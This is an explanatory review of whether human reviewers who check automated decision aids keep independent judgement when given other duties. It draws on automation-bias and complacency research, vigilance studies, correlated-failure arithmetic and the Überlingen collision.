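# Whether Human Reviewers Keep Independent Judgement When Given Other Duties Alongside Automated Decision Aids

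## What independent judgement is and what would count as losing it

In human review of automated decisions, software classifies a case or recommends an action, and a person can accept or overrule the result. Organisations often introduce this arrangement when they automate a job that somebody already did. A classifier takes over the sorting of radar contacts, X-ray films, alarms or online posts, and the person who used to sort them stays on as a check. Because checking seems to take less time than sorting, that person also takes on other work. Every case is nominally reviewed twice, but the second review is useful only if the person still forms their own judgement, which an outside observer cannot easily determine.

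### The basic terms

An *automated decision aid* is software whose output a person has to check, such as a program that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram (a breast X-ray). The *reviewer* is the person who checks it, here the radiologist who decides whether to call the patient back. *Secondary duties* are other work assigned for the same period, such as the shift log that a control-room operator fills in while watching an alarm display. *Independent judgement* is a conclusion that the reviewer reaches from the underlying evidence and would have reached whatever the aid's output. A moderator who would remove a threatening post whether the classifier had flagged it or cleared it has judged independently.

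The second half of that last definition is the more important, because a reviewer can examine the evidence and still draw her conclusion partly from the aid. A radiologist may study a film closely, notice a faint shadow, and dismiss it because the program left the area unmarked. A reviewer who corrects her own wrong answer after good advice from the aid has also given up independence on that case, but the patient benefits. Independence matters most when the aid is wrong, so the most informative measure is the *catch rate on aid errors*, the share of the aid's mistakes that the reviewer detects.

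Reviewers can go along with those mistakes in two ways. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) traces the distinction to experiments by Skitka and colleagues on aviation monitoring. In an *omission error*, the reviewer misses a problem because the aid did not report it, as when a radar operator overlooks a target that the program failed to highlight. In a *commission error*, the reviewer follows a wrong output despite available evidence against it, as when a doctor changes a sound prescription because the software raised a false warning.

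Two further terms describe the tendencies behind these errors. *Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes call for, as when an operator checks a reliable alarm panel once an hour but the plant requires a check every ten minutes. *Automation bias* means giving an aid's output more weight than it deserves relative to other available evidence, as when a recruiter rejects an applicant because of a low software score despite a strong CV.

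Researchers distinguish complacency from automation bias in different ways. Mosier and colleagues, whose definition *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes, described automation bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", and included both omission and commission errors in it. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link incorrect advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats the two as overlapping, with attention central to both. It is simplest to use "complacency" for how often the reviewer looks at the evidence and "automation bias" for what the reviewer makes of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that automation bias also occurs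 in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and adds that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and the person's accountability.

Complacency is the more contested term. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reports that most definitions require that a person is monitoring an automated system, monitors it less often than some norm, and performs poorly as a result. Critics find the last requirement circular because it defines the behaviour by its supposed effect. They would instead compare how often the person checks with an optimal rate. The choice of definition matters in practice when the aid rarely makes errors. If it makes none for a month, a reviewer who hardly checks it in that time is complacent only under the critics' definition.

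Alberdi and colleagues object that the word also implies criticism of the operator. They cite Wickens and Dixon's argument that operators who know an aid is imperfect may still choose to depend on it to save mental effort for other tasks. This is plausible for a reviewer with secondary duties, and it puts at least some of the responsibility on whoever set the workload. In their own study of mammography, Alberdi and colleagues found that the aid increased errors by some readers on some cases, and that such effects could occur alongside reported mistrust of the tool. Asking reviewers whether they trust the software is therefore not enough to establish whether they still judge for themselves.

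A reviewer can lose independent judgement at several points in the work. Alberdi and colleagues describe a reader who cuts short the search of the film, a reader who drops a decision to recall the patient after seeing that the program marked nothing, and a reader who becomes less cautious about borderline features while waiting for the program's prompts. Only the first reader fails to look. A reviewer can also exercise judgement in some cases and not in others within the same hour. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives an example from recruitment in *Meaningful human involvement*. Software scores candidates red, amber or green, and a manager reads the green applications properly but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button each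 time.

### Three staffing arrangements

The phrase "human in the loop" covers three broadly different ways an organisation can place a person alongside a decision aid.

A *dedicated reviewer* only checks throughout the period, such as a radiologist assigned to second readings for the morning. A *reviewer with added duties* checks and does other work during the same period, such as a ship's officer who monitors the collision alarm while handling the radio. A *person on call* does other work or rests until an alarm or a colleague summons them, such as an engineer carrying a pager.

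The on-call person does not check for problems the aid misses, because a missed problem raises no alarm and so nobody calls. The role depends on how well the person takes over once called, which is a separate skill from spotting a failure that raises no alarm.

A reviewer with added duties is harder to classify because the role can change during a shift. On a quiet afternoon, a ship's officer checks the display every few minutes. When other work piles up, the officer looks only when an alarm sounds, and during that time is on call rather than keeping watch, whatever the duty roster shows. An assessment that records only whether a reviewer was present would miss this change.

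### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose that 10,000 items arrive and 100 of them are harmful. The classifier finds 90 of these and misses 10. For simplicity, assume also that it raises no false alarms, the reviewer sees every item, and the reviewer overrules the classifier only when it is wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the classifier's misses leaves 2 harmful items in place, while one who catches 20% leaves 8.

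| Catch rate on aid errors | Harmful items left | Times the reviewer overrules | Agreement with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 99.90% |
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 99.92% |
| 20% | 8 | 2 | 99.98% |
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 100.00% |

The figure of 2 is what people usually have in mind when they count on a second check. If the classifier misses 10% of harmful items and the reviewer misses 20%, then two checks that fail independently should both miss 10% × 20% = 2% of them. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, give the general form for a reader and a cancer-detection program that examine the same film separately:

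P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance

The covariance term measures how far the reviewer and the classifier tend to miss the same harmful items. If it is zero, the share of harmful items that both miss is the product of their miss rates. If the classifier misses 10 of 100 harmful items and the reviewer misses 20, including 8 of the classifier's 10, then 8% of harmful items escape both checks. The product of the miss rates accounts for 2 percentage points of that, and the covariance accounts for the other 6.

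A positive covariance can arise even when the aid has not influenced the reviewer. Some cases are hard for everyone, so a reviewer who has never seen the aid's output may still err where the aid did. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written separately to one specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The covariance can also arise because the aid influenced the reviewer. Ghanem points out that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine.

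Ghanem proposes measuring correlated failure by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the machine's own errors by their miss rate on *seeded errors*, which are faults planted without reference to the machine. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. A reviewer who misses 80% of the machine's errors and 20% of the seeded ones scores 4. That score is a warning, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer has lost independence or the machine's errors are simply harder to spot than the seeded ones.

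Whether a reviewer has lost independent judgement depends on the *unaided baseline*, which is how well the same reviewer does on the same cases without the aid. For example, a reviewer who sees the classifier's verdicts might catch 2 of 10 items it gets wrong. If the reviewer would have caught 8 working alone, the aid has caused 6 misses. If the reviewer would have caught only 2 anyway, no judgement has been lost, though the organisation still has a poor second check and ought to know it.

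Nuclear safety analysts have quantified this sort of dependence since 1983, using a method called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). It has five levels of dependence, and the chance that a second human action fails once the first has failed rises with each level. Under its formulas, a reviewer in the example who misses 20% when working independently would leave 2 of the 10 misses in place at zero dependence, 2.4 at low, 3.1 at moderate, 6 at high and all 10 at complete dependence. The reviewer who leaves 8 falls between high and complete.

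These figures illustrate the problem and should not be used as predictions. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that the weights behind the levels never had a documented technical basis. Their preliminary estimates, from student operators on a reactor simulator, range from about 20% to 100% dependence across eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on one or two trials in which both actions failed. The method also concerns one human action following another, so it applies only by analogy to a person who checks software.

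### Why a high agreement rate proves nothing

The classifier is right 99.9% of the time, so reviewers will nearly always agree with it, whether they study each item or press "accept" without reading. In the table, the agreement rates of a perfect reviewer and one who accepts everything differ by a tenth of a percentage point. If the workflow sends only flagged items to a person, the reviewer never sees the 10 misses.

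A lower agreement rate does not prove independence either. A reviewer who catches none of the classifier's misses and wrongly overrules 50 of its correct results agrees with it 99.5% of the time, and by that measure looks more independent than the perfect reviewer.

Research on reliance has run into the same difficulty. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) classifies what people do after receiving advice by whether their first decision was right, whether the advice was right, and whether they changed their mind. It notes that reliance cannot be inferred when the first decision already matches the advice. Many workplaces cannot apply this scheme because reviewers see the AI's verdict from the start and nobody records a first decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of reliance measures, excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or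 switching to the AI's answer. It kept 22 papers out of 729 search results.

Team accuracy can also mislead. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some researchers compare the joint result of person and AI with that of the person alone. In the example, a reviewer who misses 20 of the 100 harmful items unaided could stop reading and accept every AI decision, and the team would miss only 10, even though it no longer had a second check. An organisation might reasonably accept that trade-off, but it should then stop counting the reviewer as a safeguard.

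Frequent agreement can still justify a closer look. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the ICO's 2019 advice that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its output. The second condition is the one that matters, and an agreement rate cannot show whether it holds.

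### What a direct test would need

A direct test of whether secondary duties erode independent judgement would have the same people review with the same aid, both with and without other duties. It would score them only on the aid's errors. It would also measure their unaided performance under both workloads, because other duties may hurt detection even without an aid. Suppose unaided reviewers catch 80% of the relevant cases when checking is their only task and 60% when they have other work, but only 30% when they have both the other work and the aid. Workload alone then accounts for 20 points of the fall, and the aid's presence for the other 30. Without the unaided figure for busy reviewers, all 50 points would look like lost independence.

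The test would have to run for weeks. People settle into habits with an aid after seeing it work many times, which is why Wickens and colleagues studied the first failure after repeated exposure to correct automation. In an hour-long session with an error every few minutes, participants learn to expect errors. The *base rate*, the share of all cases that are real threats, faults or violations, raises a similar problem. Strigini and colleagues point out that the trial of their mammography program used a far higher proportion of cancers than the under 1% found in a screened population, which kept the trial short but may have changed how the readers behaved. At the rate in the example, a test would need 100,000 items to produce 100 natural aid errors. Seeded errors would shorten the test but would make errors more common than they are on the job.

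The later sections give more weight to studies that are closer to this design. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell and colleagues, 2017) comes fairly close on some points. Its experiment included a control condition without decision support, counted errors separately for correct and incorrect support, and interrupted participants in some scenarios. Correct support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than in the control condition. This is good evidence that an aid can make people perform worse than they would without it. It is much weaker evidence about secondary duties, since an interruption during a prescribing task is very different from a second job held for weeks. The wider literature also has little on experienced reviewers. Of the 22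 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, who lacked the practised unaided judgement that a former operator brings to the post.

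## How other duties reduce checking of an automated aid

Most of the evidence on whether other duties weaken checking comes from laboratory sessions of an hour or two, in which students and other non-pilots work at a simulated cockpit. A direct test would take weeks, but some of these experiments make the most important comparison, between people who only check an aid and people who check it while doing something else.

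### The Task Battery experiments

Many of these experiments use the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer simulation of cockpit work that NASA developed for research on workload. It shows several tasks on the screen at once. In the tracking task, the participant moves a joystick to keep a drifting target inside a square. In the fuel-management task, the participant switches pumps on and off to hold the tanks at a set level. In the system-monitoring task, the participant watches a row of gauges whose pointers normally waver around the middle. A pointer that runs to the top or bottom indicates a malfunction, which the participant corrects by pressing a key. Experimenters can automate any of these tasks and decide how often the automation fails. Researchers still use the battery. *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation* (2024), for example, re-analyses data from 40 students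 who tracked a target, handled radio messages and watched four gauges with a warning system that was 70% reliable.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the experiment that set the pattern for later studies. In four 30-minute sessions, forty people did tracking and fuel management by hand while an automated routine monitored the gauges and dealt with malfunctions. Participants were supposed to notice and step in when the routine missed a malfunction, so the experiment measured omission errors. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every 10 minutes.

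Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review reports that after about 20 minutes with the automation, participants caught 33% of its failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when its reliability kept changing. For comparison, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, report that participants caught over 70% of malfunctions when they watched the gauges themselves with no automation.

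As a control, Parasuraman and colleagues then gave participants the automated gauges as their only task. Participants detected failures very efficiently, whether the routine's reliability was constant or variable. The 33% detection rate therefore can't be explained by hard-to-read gauges, or by automation making everyone who monitors it inattentive. Workload alone does not explain it either, because people who did every task by hand still caught over 70%. The large drop appeared only when participants had both an aid they could rely on and other work to do.

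That comparison did not include people with neither other work nor an aid. An earlier study for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, by Thackray and Touchstone (1989) included a similar group. Its participants watched a simulated air traffic display for possible conflicts between aircraft and had no other task. Some had a computer aid that occasionally failed to detect a conflict, and others had no aid. The results did not support the researchers' expectation that people with the aid would be less alert and miss more of the conflicts it failed to report. The match is imperfect because the task and participants were different, but the result agrees with the 1993 control in that people whose only job was to monitor kept monitoring when they had an aid.

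Participants whose aid varied in reliability caught most of its failures, even though they had the same other duties as everyone else. This suggests that other duties do not by themselves stop people from checking. People also need to have seen the aid perform consistently for long enough to decide that it can be left alone, and in this experiment 20 minutes was long enough.

A reviewer at work sees failures far less often than these participants did. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman tested an automated gauge task that failed only once in a 30-minute session. One group did all three cockpit tasks, another only watched the gauges, and a third did a simple visual watching task. People doing all three tasks detected the single automation failure less well than they detected malfunctions under manual control. More of them caught it when it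 came in the first 10 minutes than in the last 10, while the group that only watched the gauges caught it equally well early and late. Other duties thus reduced detection even when failures were rare, at least within half an hour.

Monitoring seems to worsen with longer exposure to automation. In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007), participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures, and were tested on whether they would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Monitoring grew worse as the system became more reliable, as participants gained experience with it, and as the displays became more demanding to read. The impairment was severe at realistic levels of reliability. Bailey's (2004) doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task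 Complexity*, describes two studies of the same design and adds that participants who reported more trust in the automation, more confidence in it and more frequent use of it monitored it less well overall. The two documents probably describe the same research, so they should not count as separate confirmation. Because all participants flew manually throughout, these studies show how reliability and experience affect monitoring by people who are already busy, but not how much being busy contributed to the impairment.

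In other experiments, people also monitored automation less well when it was more reliable. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 non-pilots in 2009 after either 30 or 60 minutes of training on the automation, and found more complacency when reliability was constant and high. Merritt and colleagues cite an experiment in which people detected more failures as the aid became less reliable, but still fewer than they detected under manual control. If an organisation improves its classifier, its busy reviewers will therefore probably catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. The total number of missed errors may still fall, because the classifier makes fewer errors.

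### Professionals and real cockpits

Students in a laboratory have little at stake and no professional habits of checking, so trained staff may behave differently. Metzger and Parasuraman tested working air traffic controllers in two sets of experiments. In the first, published in 2001, controllers either directed simulated traffic or only monitored it while pilots chose their own routes. When traffic was heavy, controllers were worse at spotting conflicts if they were only monitoring. In the second, published in 2005, experienced controllers used an aid that predicted conflicts. When the aid was accurate, it improved their performance and reduced their workload. However, the aid failed to flag one particular conflict, and controllers were more likely to detect that conflict when working without the aid.

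This is one of the more relevant findings for a reviewer who used to do the job unaided. The controllers had years of practice at detecting conflicts by eye, and the comparison with manual work shows that they could detect this one. The study therefore demonstrates that expertise does not protect against the effect of an aid. The controllers also had the routine duties of a control position, and Metzger and Parasuraman did not test them without those duties, so the study cannot establish how much the duties contributed.

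Gouraud and colleagues describe other controller studies with similar findings. Endsley and Rodgers found that controllers who passively watched recorded traffic were poor at detecting conflicts in it. Willems and Truitt found that controllers in the same passive role answered questions about the traffic more slowly, and recalled less of it as the traffic grew.

Incident reports suggest that distraction by other work is also common outside the laboratory. *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, Gawron's (2019) review of complacency research, describes Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 incidents that aviation staff reported to a US safety database between 1986 and 1992. The largest category of error was failure to monitor available information. The most frequent reason for this failure was distraction by another task, ahead of over-reliance on automation. This ranking may be misleading, because people who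 file a report may find it easier to say that they were busy than that they had stopped checking. The two explanations also overlap if busy people are the ones who rely on the automation. The figures can't be used to calculate risk, because the database does not record how often pilots were equally distracted and nothing went wrong.

Gawron gives the example of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 that crashed near Miami on 29 December 1972. According to Gouraud and colleagues, the crew were concentrating on a cockpit warning light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending. The weather was clear, and the crew could see the altitude display and knew how to read it, but everyone was working on the light.

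### Why attention moves to the other work

Most researchers in the area now start from the explanation in Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, which is that complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. People usually attend to the manual tasks because neglecting them has visible results. If a participant stops steering in the Task Battery, the target drifts out of the square within seconds, but neglecting the automated gauges has no visible effect until the automation fails, and may have none even then.

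The account also explains why the problem grows with time. When a person checks less and nothing goes wrong, checking less seems safe, so they check even less. Parasuraman and Manzey describe this as a feedback loop that can end in "learned carelessness". Noticing a failure interrupts the loop. This fits the behaviour of the participants whose aid kept changing in reliability, which upset their confidence every few minutes. The loop also suggests why a moderator with a full queue might gradually read fewer of the posts a classifier has cleared, without deciding to do so.

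Records of where people look support the account. Gouraud and colleagues cite several studies, including Metzger and Parasuraman's, in which operators made fewer eye movements to the raw information with automation than when working manually. Other researchers found that operators called up system parameters less often in automated mode. These measurements are useful because they show a change in behaviour before any error occurs. A low detection rate alone could mean that people looked but misread what they saw.

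A high workload also makes people more willing to hand a task to automation. Gawron describes experiments by Riley in which students had to classify characters as letters or numbers while correcting the position of a marker on the screen. They could let an automated system do the classifying, and 35% did so under normal conditions, compared with 50% under high workload. The proportion did not fall after the automation had failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the automation throughout the period when it was failing.

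Prinzel and colleagues, also described by Gawron, gave 40 students a questionnaire that measures a person's tendency to complacency and then had them do the three Task Battery jobs in two 40-minute sessions. Students with high complacency scores did worse than the rest at both monitoring the automated gauges and manual tracking. They should have tracked better if they had simply moved their attention from the gauges to the tracking, so this result fits less well with the others. They also scored higher on a scale of proneness to boredom. For some people, then, the attention that leaves the automated task does not go to the other duty, and an employer who accepts less checking may not get more of the other work done.

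Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects both experts and beginners and that simple practice does not remove it. This is a strong reason to doubt that choosing experienced reviewers or reminding them to be careful can solve the problem.

### Whether checking less is a mistake

Moray and Inagaki objected in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missed failures don't prove anyone did anything wrong. A person with several things to watch cannot watch them all constantly, so the sensible policy is to look more often at sources that change often or matter a lot, and rarely at a source that almost never goes wrong. Someone who follows this policy perfectly will still miss some failures while looking elsewhere. This supports the definition of complacency that compares a person's checking with an optimal rate.

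A standard model from the theory of inspection shows how to calculate such a rate. It is an illustration here, and none of the experiments above used it. Suppose that each look at the aid costs *c*, in lost time on other work. The aid fails at a rate of λ per hour, and each failure costs *C* per hour until somebody notices it. If the reviewer looks every *T* hours, the looks cost *c/T* per hour. A failure can begin at any moment between two looks, so on average it lasts *T/2* hours before the next one, and failures cost λ*CT/2* per hour. The total is

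cost per hour = c/T + λCT/2

Looking more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

best interval between checks = √(2c/(λC))

If each check costs a reviewer £1, the aid fails once in 50 hours, and a failure costs £100 an hour until it is noticed, the best interval between checks is one hour. If other duties raise the cost of each check to £4, because the reviewer has to break off a phone call or leave a queue, the best interval doubles. If the aid improves and fails 100 times less often, the best interval becomes ten times as long.

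| Situation | Best interval | Average delay before discovery | Chance of seeing a fault that lasts 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A look costs £1, one failure in 50 hours | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 50% |
| A look costs £4 | 2 hours | 1 hour | 25% |
| Failures 100 times rarer | 10 hours | 5 hours | 5% |
| Both changes | 20 hours | 10 hours | 2.5% |

The last column goes slightly beyond the model, which assumes that a failure continues until somebody finds it. It is included because many errors can be caught only briefly. A wrongly cleared suitcase, for example, leaves an X-ray machine in seconds. With both changes, the best interval between checks is longer than a working day, so a rational reviewer could go through most shifts without checking at all. The organisation would then have almost no second check, even with a person in the post.

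Moray and Inagaki's argument is convincing about blame but less reassuring about safety, for two reasons that follow from the formula. First, the reviewer and the organisation may put different values into it. The reviewer directly feels the effects of stopping to check, such as unanswered calls or a missed target, while a patient, a passenger or a member of the public suffers most of the harm from a failure. A reviewer who gives that harm a hundredth of its true weight will wait ten times too long between checks. Second, the reviewer has to guess the failure rate. An aid that has never visibly failed might fail once a year or once a decade, and the reviewer's own checks are too few to tell which. People may also base their estimate on what others tell them. Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, point out that earlier research concentrated on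 the reliability people had experienced, and set out to study the effect of the reliability they expected. A manager who introduces a classifier as "99.9% accurate" creates such an expectation from the first day.

The experiments mostly cannot distinguish rational neglect from misplaced trust. An aid that handles seven of every eight malfunctions leaves the participant an eighth as many to find, and the formula then lengthens the interval between checks by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. A rational checker would therefore also detect fewer malfunctions than someone under manual control. Rational neglect could also explain why people monitor less well when the displays are harder to read, since each look then takes more effort. The behaviour of Riley's pilots is harder to explain this way. A third of them kept using automation that was failing throughout, and no sensible estimate of its reliability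 would have justified that for long, unless they had not noticed the failures.

The two views have similar practical implications. If people check less because checking now takes more time or attention away from their other duties, telling them to be vigilant will achieve little, and the organisation has to make checking quicker and easier or give them fewer other duties. Parasuraman and Manzey's account, in which attention goes to the task that demands it, leads to the same advice.

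### Whether a second task can keep a watcher alert

Managers sometimes defend secondary duties by arguing that a person who only watches a reliable machine will get bored and miss things anyway. A well-established finding supports this. In the 1940s Mackworth, a British psychologist studying radar operators, asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps as time went on, and much of the decline came in the first half-hour. Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare signals the *vigilance decrement*. It differs from complacency because it occurs even when there is no automation to trust. Rarity makes it worse, and Gouraud and colleagues cite an experiment by Manly and colleagues in which people detected more probable signals more often.

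If vigilance falls because watching is too easy and the mind drifts, a little extra activity might restore it. But if watching is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention, a second task would use it up faster.

There is evidence that people's minds drift while they monitor automation, and also that monitoring is demanding. Gouraud and colleagues favour the idea that the mind drifts. They review research on *mind wandering*, which means thinking about matters unrelated to the task, and report that it takes up between 24% and 60% of people's time, depending on the study. Casner and Schooler asked pilots at intervals what they were thinking about while they flew an approach in a simulator. With more automation, pilots who had no interaction with the system were more likely to be thinking about something unrelated. They mostly did not use the spare time to plan the rest of the flight.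 Gouraud and colleagues also acknowledge a body of research that found monitoring stressful and mentally demanding. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) found the same in a driving simulator, where participants watched the road for hazards from a simulated automated car. As the drive went on, participants detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly, and they rated the work as demanding. A further task would probably not have relieved them.

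Mind wandering may also be a separate problem from complacency. Gouraud and colleagues suggested that a reliable aid frees attention, which then goes to unrelated thoughts, though they said the direction of the link remained uncertain. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018) tested part of this idea on 16 volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, who supervised automation of varying reliability. The researchers expected more unrelated thoughts when the automation was more reliable, but concluded that mind wandering was independent of reliability. With so few participants, they could easily have missed a modest effect. If the result holds, reliability makes people check less for some reason other than mind wandering, and an activity that stops mind wandering would not necessarily restore the checking.

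The most often cited evidence that a second task can help comes from Atchley and Chan (2011), in which 45 people drove for 100 minutes on a monotonous simulated road. One group only drove, another did a spoken word task throughout, and a third did the word task only towards the end. The late task improved lane-keeping and steering when drivers were growing tired. This benefit appeared under specific conditions, since the task took little effort, used hearing and speech while driving uses mainly sight and the hands, and came when alertness was low. The drivers were also controlling the car themselves, not checking an automated system for errors. The result is good evidence that a well-timed spoken task can help a tired driver steer better, but it is little evidence about a moderator who writes reports between decisions.

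Supervision of unmanned vehicles is a closer match. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings and colleagues (2013) had 30 people each supervise four simulated vehicles for four hours with very little to do. Many of them read, ate or used their phones. The best performer paid the most attention to the simulation, but some of the next best were distracted for up to about 30% of the time. This suggests that some distraction is tolerable in a very quiet job, provided that the system alerts the operator when it needs attention. The study does not establish that distraction helped anyone, because participants chose how distracted to be, and capable people may have been able to tolerate more distraction. Much of the work also involved responding to prompts, which is closer to being on call than to looking for unannounced errors.

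Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to the actual work of reviewing in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*. Twelve people watched a simplified aircraft display for about 90 minutes and judged whether each significant change the autopilot made was correct. A change was correct if it went in the same direction as the one before, such as an increase in speed after an increase in altitude. The wait between changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds, and short waits were the most common. People took longer to respond after long waits and explored the display less with their eyes. They also explored it less as their vigilance fell over the session. Other measures, such as blinks and how wide the eyelids were open, could be used to distinguish disengagement during a long wait from the decline in vigilance over time.

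The distinction matters for secondary duties because an employer might hope to remedy either condition with extra work. Ficarella and colleagues gave nobody a second task, but their participants became more engaged when the monitored system itself required more work, which is different from having another task to do. The reaction times also exclude the roughly 10% of trials in which a participant gave no answer, and those may have included some of the worst lapses. Responding half a second late on a display where something happens every minute or so is a mild version of what happens to a reviewer who waits weeks for an error.

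These studies suggest that a second task is most likely to help when it is short and undemanding, leaves the eyes free, and comes when the watcher is already tired. Having the person handle the monitored process itself looks more promising. In a later Task Battery experiment, people monitored better after a period of controlling the gauge task manually. Work that needs the eyes or has its own deadlines drew people away from the gauges in the 1993 experiment. The shift log, the radio and the report queue are mostly this kind of work, as the fuel-pump task was. A phone can have the same effect, as it did on the safety driver in the 2018 Uber test-car crash.

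Almost all of the favourable evidence concerns alertness or control of a vehicle. Among the studies described here, only the Task Battery experiments compare how well people catch an aid's errors with and without other tasks, and people with other tasks caught a smaller share. For some jobs, there may still be a middle range of activity in which a reviewer is neither bored nor overloaded. A review of failure-detection research from MITRE, a US research organisation, includes a 1977 experiment by Ephrath and Curry with 15 professional pilots, in which the time pilots took to detect a failure did not simply rise or fall with workload. But an employer who claims that extra duties keep reviewers sharp should measure how many of the aid's errors the reviewers catch, since an alert reviewer can be busy with something else.

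### The Überlingen collision

A mid-air collision over southern Germany shows the danger of giving one controller too much other work. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft, and the automated alert was partly out of action. He was covering two workstations with separate radio frequencies because his colleague had gone to rest, which was an accepted practice on quiet nights.

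Technicians were doing maintenance on the control centre's systems that night, so the radar display could not show its usual visual warning of a conflict and the main telephone system was off. A delayed Airbus then needed guidance to land at nearby Friedrichshafen airport. The controller handled it from the second workstation and tried several times to telephone the airport, but the backup line did not work. While he did this, the other two aircraft converged at the same altitude. He noticed less than a minute before the collision and told the Russian crew to descend. The onboard collision-avoidance systems issued commands for the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. An audible conflict alert sounded in the control room about half a minute before the collision, but the German investigators found no sign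 that anyone there had noticed it.

Überlingen is strong evidence about divided attention. One trained controller had two screens, two frequencies and a telephone that did not work, and an urgent task drew him away from a more dangerous situation. It is poor evidence of deference to an aid, because no working system was indicating that the aircraft were safe. He may have been used to seeing a visual warning and taken its absence as a sign that all was well, but nobody can separate that from the effect of being busy elsewhere. Controllers in Karlsruhe, who had a working alert, saw the conflict about two minutes before the collision and tried to telephone Zurich, but could not get through. They also had no Airbus to bring in to Friedrichshafen, so the comparison cannot show whether the working alert or their undivided attention made the difference.

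## How an aid's verdict changes the reading of the evidence

A reviewer can examine the evidence and still lose independent judgement if the aid's verdict changes how they interpret it. A radiologist may notice a faint shadow but dismiss it because the program left the area unmarked. She has already looked at the film, so more time to study it might not help her. Fewer duties and easier checking are obvious remedies for reviewers who look too rarely, but they may do little for those who look and then defer to the aid. To distinguish between these problems, researchers need to know what each reviewer looked at, which the early experiments mostly could not show.

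### Wrong directives in a simulated cockpit

Much of the early evidence on commission errors comes from simulated cockpits. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and displayed what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

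The flights contained 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong directive on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. (The report's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but missing 2.44 out of six is an accuracy of 59%.) Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

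The aid still improved the overall score. On the 88 events that it handled correctly, students with the aid responded correctly to 83 and those without it to 72. Over all 100 events, students with the aid averaged 89 correct responses and those without it 84, so total accuracy alone would not have shown the harm from the wrong directives.

The figure for omission errors is stronger than the one for commission errors because it has an unaided baseline. Students without an aid had no directives to follow, so nobody can say how many of the 3.92 commission errors would have happened anyway. The number should have been close to zero, since the gauges were accurate and anyone who read them could have rejected every wrong directive. But the experiment did not record whether students read a gauge before pressing the button. All of them were steering throughout, and some may have pressed it without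 looking.

Students followed most of the aid's wrong directives even though they underestimated its accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, so excessive faith in the aid does not seem to explain the errors. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66. In a follow-up experiment, which also tested crews of two, instructing participants to verify every directive made no significant difference. Training that described omission and commission errors did not reduce omission errors, but participants who received it followed 2.59 of six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training.

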